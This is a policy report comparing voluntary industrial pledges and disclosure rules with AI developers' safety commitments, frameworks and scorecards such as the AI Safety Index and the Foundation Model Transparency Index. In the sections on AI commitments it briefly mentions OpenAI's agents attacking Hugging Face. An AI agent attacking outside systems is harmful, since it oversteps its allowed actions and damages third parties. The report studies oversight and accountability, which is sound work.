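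Economists who tried to isolate the programme's effect reached opposite conclusions. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies from 1991 to 1993. After modelling separately which companies would join, they estimated that participation cut releases of the targeted chemicals by about 28%. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, found no such benefit in the chemical industry. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, attributed the fall among participants to a trend that began before the programme. Bi and Khanna (2012) re-examined the data site by site and found, as Khanna and Damon had, that the programme worked.

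Researchers disagree partly about which chemicals to count. Two of the 17 damage the ozone layer, and companies were already legally required to phase them out. A company that used a lot of them would therefore have cut its total sharply even without joining the programme. Gamper-Rabindran excluded both. The rest of the disagreement is about what participants would have done without the programme. If companies joined because they already had cuts under way, a researcher who projects their earlier trend forward will find that the programme had little effect, while one who compares them with companies of similar size and type may find a large effect.

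The dispute has lasted despite a numerical target, yearly data and hundreds of companies. Anyone can see from the data that the country met the target, but not what effect the pledge had.

### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the British government invited food and drink companies, retailers and other employers in England to sign pledges on diet, alcohol, exercise and health at work. A restaurant chain might promise to print calories on its menus, or a brewer to put health information on its labels. The companies wrote plans and reported their own progress each year.

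Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, looked for signs that the actions on food companies promised under the Public Health Responsibility Deal had begun before the pledge. They judged that 37% of the actions were clearly already under way and another 37% possibly were. The Deal could more plausibly have prompted the remaining quarter or so.

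This method needs no comparison group, so it is useful where nearly every large company has signed, but it depends heavily on judgement. A company may have started to reduce salt before it signed and then gone further because of the pledge, and a researcher working from documents could miss that. Knai and colleagues found many of the progress reports too thin or too inconsistent to show how much the companies had done. The pledges also left out some of the measures with the best evidence, such as changing prices and restricting advertising, so a company could keep every promise and have little effect on what people ate.

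### The Toxics Release Inventory

The inventory behind the pollution studies came from a disclosure law that Congress passed after the Bhopal disaster. The law required industrial sites to report their releases of listed chemicals but not to reduce them, and the EPA published the first figures in 1989.

The figures surprised investors. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the first release lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day it came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later reported larger cuts in emissions than others in their industries. This fits the idea that embarrassment in front of investors changes conduct. But these companies may also have had the cheapest improvements left to make, and because every large site had to start reporting at the same time,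 there was no similar group of American sites without the requirement to compare them with.

A more basic problem is that the sites report their own releases, often from estimates rather than measurements. A manager can lower the reported figure by fitting a filter, changing the estimation method, switching to an unlisted chemical, or keeping use just below the amount that triggers reporting.

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the companies' reports against EPA air monitors. When companies reported large falls in emissions, nearby monitors did not always show similar falls. De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many collections of natural measurements, 1 is the first digit about 30% of the time and higher digits are progressively rarer, a pattern called Benford's law. Accurate reports should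 follow this pattern if the monitors' readings do, but the companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, two closely regulated chemicals, did not.

A mismatch does not prove that anyone lied. A monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other factories, and wind carries chemicals away from the monitor. Unusual digits can come from rounding and crude estimates. Still, the result limits what the inventory can show about any programme, including Responsible Care and 33/50, because researchers measured the effects of both with figures the companies supplied.

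### Mine-safety records in financial reports

Federal inspectors, not mine owners, issue citations for safety violations in American mines, and the Mine Safety and Health Administration has posted these citations on its website since 2000. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a section to the Dodd-Frank financial reform act that required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' serious citations in their financial reports. When inspectors found an immediate danger to life, the company had to tell investors within four business days.

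The law therefore revealed almost nothing new. It combined public information about each company's mines and put it where investors would see it. Companies not registered with the SEC, most of them privately owned, were exempt, so they serve as a comparison group.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines covered by the rule with 23,533 others between 2002 and 2013. After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries fell by 13% at the covered mines relative to the others. The researchers counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week, because these are hard to hide. Covered coal mines also produced about 7% less coal per hour worked, a loss the researchers estimated at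 roughly 0.9% of revenue.

The citations might have fallen because inspectors became more lenient once a serious citation had larger consequences. If so, they would probably have recorded serious violations as minor ones, which companies did not have to disclose. But minor citations also fell, and so did injuries.

The disaster is harder to rule out as the cause. Mines become safer after a nearby catastrophe even without new disclosure. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates in the same state were between 18% and 80% lower in the second year afterwards. Comparing the change in one group of mines with the change in the other (difference-in-differences) removes this effect if all mines react alike, but public outrage could have frightened large listed companies more than small private ones. Christensen and colleagues looked at 2006, when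 another West Virginia disaster led to a law that applied to every mine, and found that the two groups responded in the same way. This is only one precedent, though it closely resembles the case in question.

Investors may have supplied some of the pressure. Before the rule, share prices did not measurably move when the agency posted an immediate danger on its website. Once the rule was in force, they fell by an average of 0.7% relative to the market in the five trading days after the inspector's order. The fall was about 2% for a company's first such announcement. Mutual funds also sold more of their shares in these companies. These estimates are imprecise, and about three quarters of the companies never had to make such an announcement, so fear of a falling share price may not be the whole explanation.

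The rule may also have worked by showing senior managers their company's safety violations four times a year, in the financial reports they have to certify. In experiments, individuals who track their progress get closer to their goals. Seeing the violations may have had a similar effect on managers, even if no investor read about them.

### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can each year inspect less than 1% of the workplaces it regulates. In 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 in most regions, or $45,000 in the others. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications.

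Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to estimate the effect of publicity through regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. A factory fined $41,000 was probably about as dangerous as one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the local paper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so managers had no reason to push for a fine just below it, and the fines do not cluster there.

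Johnson then looked at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres. The 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* reports that over the next three years, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, or 73% fewer, at those near a publicised workplace. Serious accidents also became less common. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%, so a story about a nearby workplace seems to have reduced violations more than a direct inspection would.

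According to the published study, OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate in the draft was, conservatively, 40 or more. Such conversions depend on many assumptions, and the basic estimate comes only from cases with fines within $10,000 of the cutoff. OSHA also did not follow its rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 25 to 30 percentage points.

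Johnson found that OSHA press releases improved safety only where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself was unionised. The most likely explanation, according to *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020), is that bad publicity gives workers more leverage, and unions help them use it. Fear of inspectors alone would not easily explain the pattern, because reminding managers that OSHA fines people should have improved safety wherever they read the news. Places with strong unions may differ in other ways too.

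### Which features went with real change

Programmes with good evidence of change more often have a specific measure, figures that people can compare across companies, outside checks, sanctions, and an audience able to act.

| Programme | Specific measure | Comparable figures | Outside checks | Sanctions | Audience able to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before certification | No | Only from the federal inventory | No | Expulsion, never used | Weak | Pollution no better, possibly worse; accidents better |
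| 33/50 | Yes | Yes, self-reported | Few | No | Some | Disputed |
| Responsibility Deal (food) | In some pledges | No | No | No | Weak | About three quarters of actions clearly or possibly under way already |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Yes, self-reported | Few | For failing to report | Investors and neighbours | Large reported falls, not always matched by monitors |
| Mine-safety records | Yes | Yes | Federal inspectors | Fines and closures | Investors | Injuries down 13% |
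| OSHA press releases | Yes | Fines and violations | Federal inspectors | Fines | Workers, where unions are strong | Violations at nearby workplaces down 73% |

Comparing six programmes can't show which features matter most, because the features tend to occur together. The mining and workplace programmes had nearly all of them, but binding laws also backed those programmes. A sceptic could say that the laws changed companies' behaviour and publicity only added to their effect.

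Two of the studies come close to isolating a single feature. In mining, injuries fell when companies had to show their safety records to investors, even though the inspectors, fines and public records stayed the same. Workplaces near the publicised ones improved after the same kind of news only where workers had bargaining power. The evidence is therefore strongest for having an audience that sees the information and can act on it. The evidence for having a specific measure is weaker, because 33/50 had a good one and economists still disagree about whether the pledge achieved anything.

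The evidence on outside checks and sanctions comes mostly from comparing whole programmes. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for American nuclear plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a government regulator with the power to close a plant. It passed its findings to that regulator twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, either of which could have made cooperation easier. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says effective programmes share three features: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a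 forum for revising the rules.

### How AI developers' pledges and reports compare

The White House and Seoul commitments resemble Responsible Care before it introduced certification. The AI companies set their own thresholds and report on themselves, and no association can expel them. Signing may also have relieved the pressure on them, as it may have for chemical companies.

**A specific measure** is mostly missing from AI companies' commitments. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power, and the White House Accord of September 2026 sets a date for hiring an auditor, but neither measures safety. Mines can count injuries because injuries are common. An AI catastrophe may never happen, and the count would stay at zero until one did, so AI companies would have to count precautions instead, such as the weeks that outside testers had with a model. But Responsible Care shows that a company can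 adopt a practice on paper without reducing the danger.

Readers of system cards can sometimes compare a model with its predecessor, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing developers is harder because each chooses many of its own tests and decides what to publish. There is no agreed equivalent of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which investors can use to compare mines.

Outside checks on AI companies are growing, but the access Anthropic and OpenAI have given assessors still depends on the companies' consent. A mine inspector, by contrast, can enter a mine and post a citation without the owner's permission.

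The voluntary pledges contain no sanctions, though California's law on safety frameworks moves the largest developers closer to the position of the mines.

**An audience able to act** on disclosures exists mainly inside the AI companies, where researchers have some of the leverage that unions gave workers near the publicised factories. After the Hugging Face attack, staff at several developers signed a joint letter. This resembles the spread of pressure that Johnson found between neighbouring workplaces, although a letter is much weaker evidence than a measured change in conduct.

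As OpenAI and Anthropic go public, a government could copy the mining rule and require them to disclose safety incidents in their financial reports. The rule was easy for mining companies to follow because federal inspectors had already collected the records. AI has no comparable independent records, so for now AI developers would be reporting what they had chosen to record about themselves, as companies did in the early reports to the Toxics Release Inventory.

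## How well AI companies have kept their commitments

Researchers who check whether AI companies keep their promises rely mostly on the companies' own documents. These can show whether a company published something it promised to publish, but they are much weaker evidence of what it does in private, such as how it guards its models.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on what each had published by 31 December 2024. They asked 30 yes-or-no questions that quote the commitments word for word, and gave a company a point each time its own documents showed that it had done what the quoted words describe. They did not use leaks, press reports or outside analyses, so a company could raise its score by publishing more.

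On average the companies earned 53% of the points (editions of the study differ by about a percentage point). OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Scores also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with zero |
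|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports on models | 64% | 0 |
| Research on harms to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Protecting unreleased model weights | 17% | 11 |

One red-teaming indicator, for example, uses the five areas that the White House text says a company's tests should cover: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; models that copy themselves; and harms to society such as bias. Amazon had described repeated rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, truthfulness and fairness. Wang and colleagues gave Amazon a zero because they found no evidence that it had tested for self-copying or tool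 use. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point.

Even here the scorers had to use judgement. In explaining Anthropic's point, they mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but neither of the areas over which Amazon lost its point. Elsewhere they credit Anthropic with publishing tests of autonomous replication. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator separately and agreed in 363 of 480 cases, or 76%. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The whole team then discussed the remaining cases until it agreed. Wang and colleagues blame much of the initial disagreement on the wording of the commitments and on how unevenly companies document their work.

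### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Adobe, for example, had said that it red-teams its image generator, Firefly, internally, but it scored zero for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Anthropic lost a point on weight security because it discussed tools for managing access in its policy but did not specifically say that it restricts access to the weights.

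Some secrecy about defences is sensible, so the low average for weight security (17%) doesn't show that most signatories leave their models unprotected. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points with fairly general statements, such as Anthropic's mention of a programme to detect insider threats. Other companies could probably make similar statements without helping anyone steal their models. The 17% is slightly uncertain because the study gives Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. The higher figure would raise the average to 23%.

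A company's silence is stronger evidence of inaction when the commitment is to reward people for reporting flaws. A company that offers a reward has reason to publicize it, because a secret reward attracts no reports. The eight companies that scored zero on this commitment had therefore probably not kept it.

The scores can also be misleading. Fourteen of the sixteen companies got full points for marking AI-generated audio and images, but only eight made models that produce either. Wang and colleagues gave the other eight the points by default, so four of Anthropic's 24 points were for marking content that its models couldn't produce. Without this commitment, the average score for all companies would be 47%.

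A company can also earn a point for one action while another of its actions works against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, but Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models.

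### Why some signatories scored higher

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74%, and non-members averaged 41%. Each of the six members scored higher than any of the ten non-members.

All 16 companies made nearly the same promises, so the promises can't explain the gap between their scores. The gap also isn't evidence that signing early or joining the Forum made companies more careful. The Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) are large or specialise in frontier models. They have more staff to test models and write reports, and the White House wrote the first round of commitments with such companies in mind. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum,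 scored 37%, below the average for the September signatories.

Membership also raised scores directly. One indicator is whether a company shares information with other companies, and another is whether it belongs to a forum that shares information about risks. Amazon and Anthropic earned both points by being members. Two points out of 30 are about 7 percentage points, a modest part of the 34-point gap.

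### The Seoul promise to publish a framework

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. In AGORA's copy, the framework had to be "focused on severe risks" and was due by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025.

METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline, and still counted twelve that December. Ten came from the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which were among the four companies that signed later.

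That leaves eight of the 20 signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of these documents, names six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without setting out how it would manage severe risks. Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 60% of signatories kept the promise, or up to 70% on a generous count that includes IBM, Samsung or both.

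Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies. METR's count stops in December 2025 and the index covers only nine companies, so the total for late 2026 is uncertain.

The timing suggests that the Seoul commitment and its deadline led some companies to publish frameworks sooner than they otherwise would have, or to publish them at all. Three frameworks predated the Seoul summit, nine more appeared by March 2025, and the total then did not change for nine months. If companies had been publishing simply because the idea was spreading, the number would probably have kept growing after the deadline.

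Evidence on whether public commitments change what AI companies do is still limited. European officials were drafting a code of practice for AI models in the same months that companies were publishing their safety frameworks, so a company that expected to need a framework for Europe might have written one even without a public commitment. A company can also publish a framework without letting it affect how it tests or releases models.

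### How vague wording protects a company

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in managing AI risks, scored the written commitments in twelve of these frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They did not try to establish whether companies carried out the commitments.

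Stelling and colleagues compared AI companies' frameworks with the practices of industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the AI field is so young. A company that copied the best-scoring feature of every framework would reach 54%. The field's youth is less of an excuse for falling short of that score, because every practice needed to reach it was already in some AI company's framework.

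Many of the gaps concern who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. Companies could copy these arrangements from banks or airlines without solving any research problem.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company could set a maximum probability for a disaster of a given size, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. Most frameworks instead use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining how to measure them.

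Some of the frameworks that METR excerpted in December 2025 show what this means for an outsider looking for a breach:

- **Amazon** wrote that when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a critical threshold, its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards". To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that the evaluations were conclusive and that whatever Amazon did was not appropriate.
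- **xAI** described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A company that says it may do something has kept its word if it doesn't.
- **Meta** set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing uniquely.

A stricter promise might read: "If a model scores above 60% on this test, we will not release it until an outside team has spent 200 hours trying to get past our safeguards and failed." Anyone who saw the test score, the team's report and the release date could tell whether the company had kept the promise.

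It is also hard to judge whether companies have kept the White House commitments. Signatories promised to "work toward" sharing information among companies and governments. Meta says it did so by publishing documents about its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for this because they think the promise means sharing more than what is already public. Their reading makes more sense, since another commitment already covers public reports, but Meta's isn't absurd. Salesforce claims credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, but doesn't specify that the offer covers its AI systems.

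Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some discretion in their commitments, because nobody knows exactly what next year's models will do or which tests will still be informative. A company that commits to a poor test may end up delaying a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical, and suggest that the current frameworks are more useful to companies for improving their own risk management than to outsiders who want to hold them to account.

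A numerical threshold lets readers verify whether a model crossed it, but that isn't enough if they don't know what the company promised to do in that case. METR notes that xAI relied more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most companies. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI's framework a D and Anthropic's, whose thresholds are mostly qualitative, a B−. The reviewers found no procedure linking a breach of xAI's thresholds to a decision about release.

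Companies also have a legal reason to word their frameworks vaguely. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its first index, published in November 2024, covered six companies. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers.

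The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. Seven specialists in AI and its governance then graded each company in six areas, although not every reviewer graded every area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the area scores, using the American scale where an A is worth 4 and an F 0.

| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Framework promised at Seoul | Answered the 2026 survey |
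|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Published | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Published | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Published | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | Published | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | Signed, not published | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | Did not sign | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Published | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | Did not sign | No |
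| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | Signed, not published | No |

Of the three companies with an F, xAI signed the Seoul promise and published a framework, Mistral signed but didn't publish one, and DeepSeek never signed. The index mostly measures how a company's practices compare with what the reviewers think is adequate, so a company can keep every promise it has made and still fail.

The institute itself has blurred the difference between breaking a commitment and falling short of a standard. Its announcement of the previous edition was titled *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), but the text says that companies fell far short of "emerging global standards", which they may never have agreed to meet.

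Where the index does address a promise directly, it sometimes relies on the company's own account. For example, it reports that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, citing Anthropic's survey response. The institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

Since 2024, the companies at the top of the index have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and the risks of using models internally, and Meta added detail to its own. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pause commitments. The same four also dropped bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

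The grades are a rough guide to changes in what companies do. Between December 2025 and July 2026, four companies' grades fell, one rose and three stayed the same. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, missing another C+ by only 0.02 points. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, and a new reviewer joined the panel, so a company's grade could fall even if it did nothing differently.

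### Objections to the index

Reviewers can give each indicator whatever weight they like. Suppose a company does excellent work on two of the six indicators in an area and nothing on the other four. A reviewer who weights all six equally gives it 1.33, a D+. A reviewer who thinks the first two matter as much as the other four combined gives it 2.0, a C, on the same evidence. The institute wants experts to use their judgement and acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

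The reviewers disagreed about companies that disclose little. Some found almost nothing to assess about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies, though that could equally mean that nobody dared to report it.

The institute also has views on AI policy. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Two of the index's indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company that considers the ban misguided therefore loses credit for disagreeing with the institute. Removing these indicators would probably change little, because they are only two of ten in one of six areas, but they give a company with a bad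 grade an easy reason to dismiss it.

Supporters of open models also object that some of the criteria in the index and the White House scorecard favor companies that keep their models on their own servers. Mistral and several Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and alter them. A developer has no reason to guard weights that it gives away, and Meta had released its main models this way when Wang and colleagues gave it zero for weight security. Supporters add that publishing weights lets independent researchers study a model without asking permission, a form of openness that even a well-written system card can't match.

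The objection is reasonable for particular indicators. It is a weaker defence of the overall grade, because a company can't recall published weights and users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. If anything, those are reasons to test more thoroughly before release. A company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework. Meta did both, and Mistral had promised to.

The Chinese government requires security assessments and filings before companies release many services, so Chinese companies have less need for voluntary pledges, which earn credit in the index. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese rules to make the comparison fairer. The reviewers still marked companies down for leaving safety to the government, and one reviewer called Z.ai's approach "complete passivity".

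### Does being graded change what companies do?

Companies have responded to the index most clearly by answering its survey. Five did so for the December 2025 edition and five for the July 2026 edition. Some answers included information that the company hadn't published. For instance, Google DeepMind and Meta described parts of their whistleblowing policies, and OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

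But xAI, which had replied to earlier surveys, didn't reply in 2026, and its grade fell from D to F. Its practices may have gotten worse, or the reviewers may have had less evidence to credit. A company that expects a bad grade may also see no point in answering the survey. If so, grading encourages disclosure mainly from companies that are already doing fairly well, which is another selection effect.

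It is harder to tell whether companies act on the recommendations. The July 2026 index criticised the lack of truly independent review of safety tests, and in November OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside organisations. But between those dates, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed outside evaluators, and the White House Accord called for audits. The recommendation may have helped people inside OpenAI who already wanted the change, but these events put much stronger pressure on the company.

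The institute itself links the newer safety frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. These deadlines may also explain Meta's rise from D to D+, since the company published the fuller framework reviewers had wanted shortly before the law was due to require one.

Experience with an older scorecard suggests that grades may influence companies through the people who use them. Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecommunications and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite research that drew on its internal documents and on interviews with companies and campaign groups, and found that the scores gave social movements clear, newsworthy information. This fits the finding that press releases about unsafe workplaces had the most effect where workers had strong unions.

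The institute could test whether publishing its recommendations changes what companies do. For each edition, it could write a long list of recommendations, publish a randomly chosen half and keep the other half sealed. If companies later carried out more of the published half, the difference would be due to publication. With only nine companies, the first few results would be imprecise, but the institute could combine results from several editions.

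### From compliance to effect

The evidence on compliance is strongest for promises to publish a document, such as the Seoul frameworks. Scores for promises about private conduct, such as protecting model weights, mainly show how much a company is willing to disclose.

None of these assessments measures whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, after it had signed, and didn't score any companies that hadn't signed. OpenAI could have scored 83% whether the commitments changed its behavior a great deal or not at all. The researchers recommend that signatories report within about six months on what they have done, partly to show whether the commitments led them to act differently. Such reports would help, but each company would have an obvious interest in what its own report concluded.

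A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to what each signatory had published by June 2023, just before the first companies signed, and to similar companies that never signed. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences, as they did for mines. But similar companies that never signed are hard to find. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek didn't sign the White House commitments, but all three were founded in 2023 and have almost no earlier record. Even a clear difference might not show that conduct had changed, because a company that has promised to be open may raise its score by describing tests it was already running.

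## What AI companies' reports on themselves reveal and change

Reporting on its own work can lead a company to change that work. Suppose a developer has to publish how much its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The employee who drafts the report has to ask for the test results. If nobody ran the test, the company finds out while there is still time to run it.

Once the company publishes its report, readers can object to what it says or omits. A researcher may notice that the developer tested its safeguards only in English, or a customer may ask why a competitor's report includes a test that this one lacks. Rivals can also copy a good test, which takes less work than inventing one.

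These effects are weaker when the company decides what goes into the report and when it comes out. It can leave out a bad result or choose tests on which its model does well. It can publish after the model is already in use, when objections can no longer delay the launch. It can black out passages for security reasons, and outsiders can't tell whether the missing text was sensitive or just embarrassing. Staff may also improve only what the report covers. If a developer publishes how often its model refuses dangerous requests in English, its engineers have a reason to improve refusals in English before other languages.

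### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other American universities have scored how much AI companies publish about their main models. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. About a third concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and the rest how people use it after release. Companies earn points for disclosing information, whether or not it reflects well on them. The researchers wrote in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that they also wanted the Index to encourage companies to share more.

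| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | Who prepared the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest fall as a deterioration in transparency. Some of the fall was real, but the averages exaggerate it because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

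The companies changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the Index in 2025 and averaged about 22. Nine companies appeared in both years. One of them, AI21 Labs, scored slightly lower in 2025, and the average for the other eight fell from about 53 to 47. That is a third of the fall in the headline average. (Wan and colleagues give two slightly different 2025 scores for both Anthropic and Meta, but the choice barely affects this result.)

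Stricter indicators can't be the whole explanation either, because IBM rose from 64 to 95 while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35 on the same indicators. But IBM also put a lot of work into its answers. Companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled. Preparing a report let them add information they had never published, and companies willing to prepare one were probably more open to begin with. Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18, had prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. It had also replaced its open flagship model with a closed one.

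Individual answers show the growing secrecy most clearly. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much text it had used to train its model, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 neither company would give the same information. Asking the same questions about each model a company releases is a fairer way to follow it over time. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) does this by applying 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 releases from 17 families of models. The 2025 Index was still the latest edition in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported its results.

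The Index has prompted companies to disclose more. In 2024 they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) suggests that the Index, together with other interventions, drives improvements in transparency. In 2025, after seeing their draft scores, companies on average clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators and gained nearly ten points. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues credit the Index with some of those disclosures.

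None of this shows that a company then protected its models better. Some points are also easy to earn. For example, a company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can earn the energy point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure.

Companies still publish more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the model's training data. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorised answers.

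Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, ranked fourth to eighth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, perhaps because business customers take on some of a model's risks and ask more questions before buying.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

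On 25 March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Google had promised in the White House commitments to report on every significant new public release within their scope. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) noted that Google had still not published a report two weeks after the launch.

Google published a six-page model card, its name for a system card, on 16 April, 22 days after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after people started using the model.

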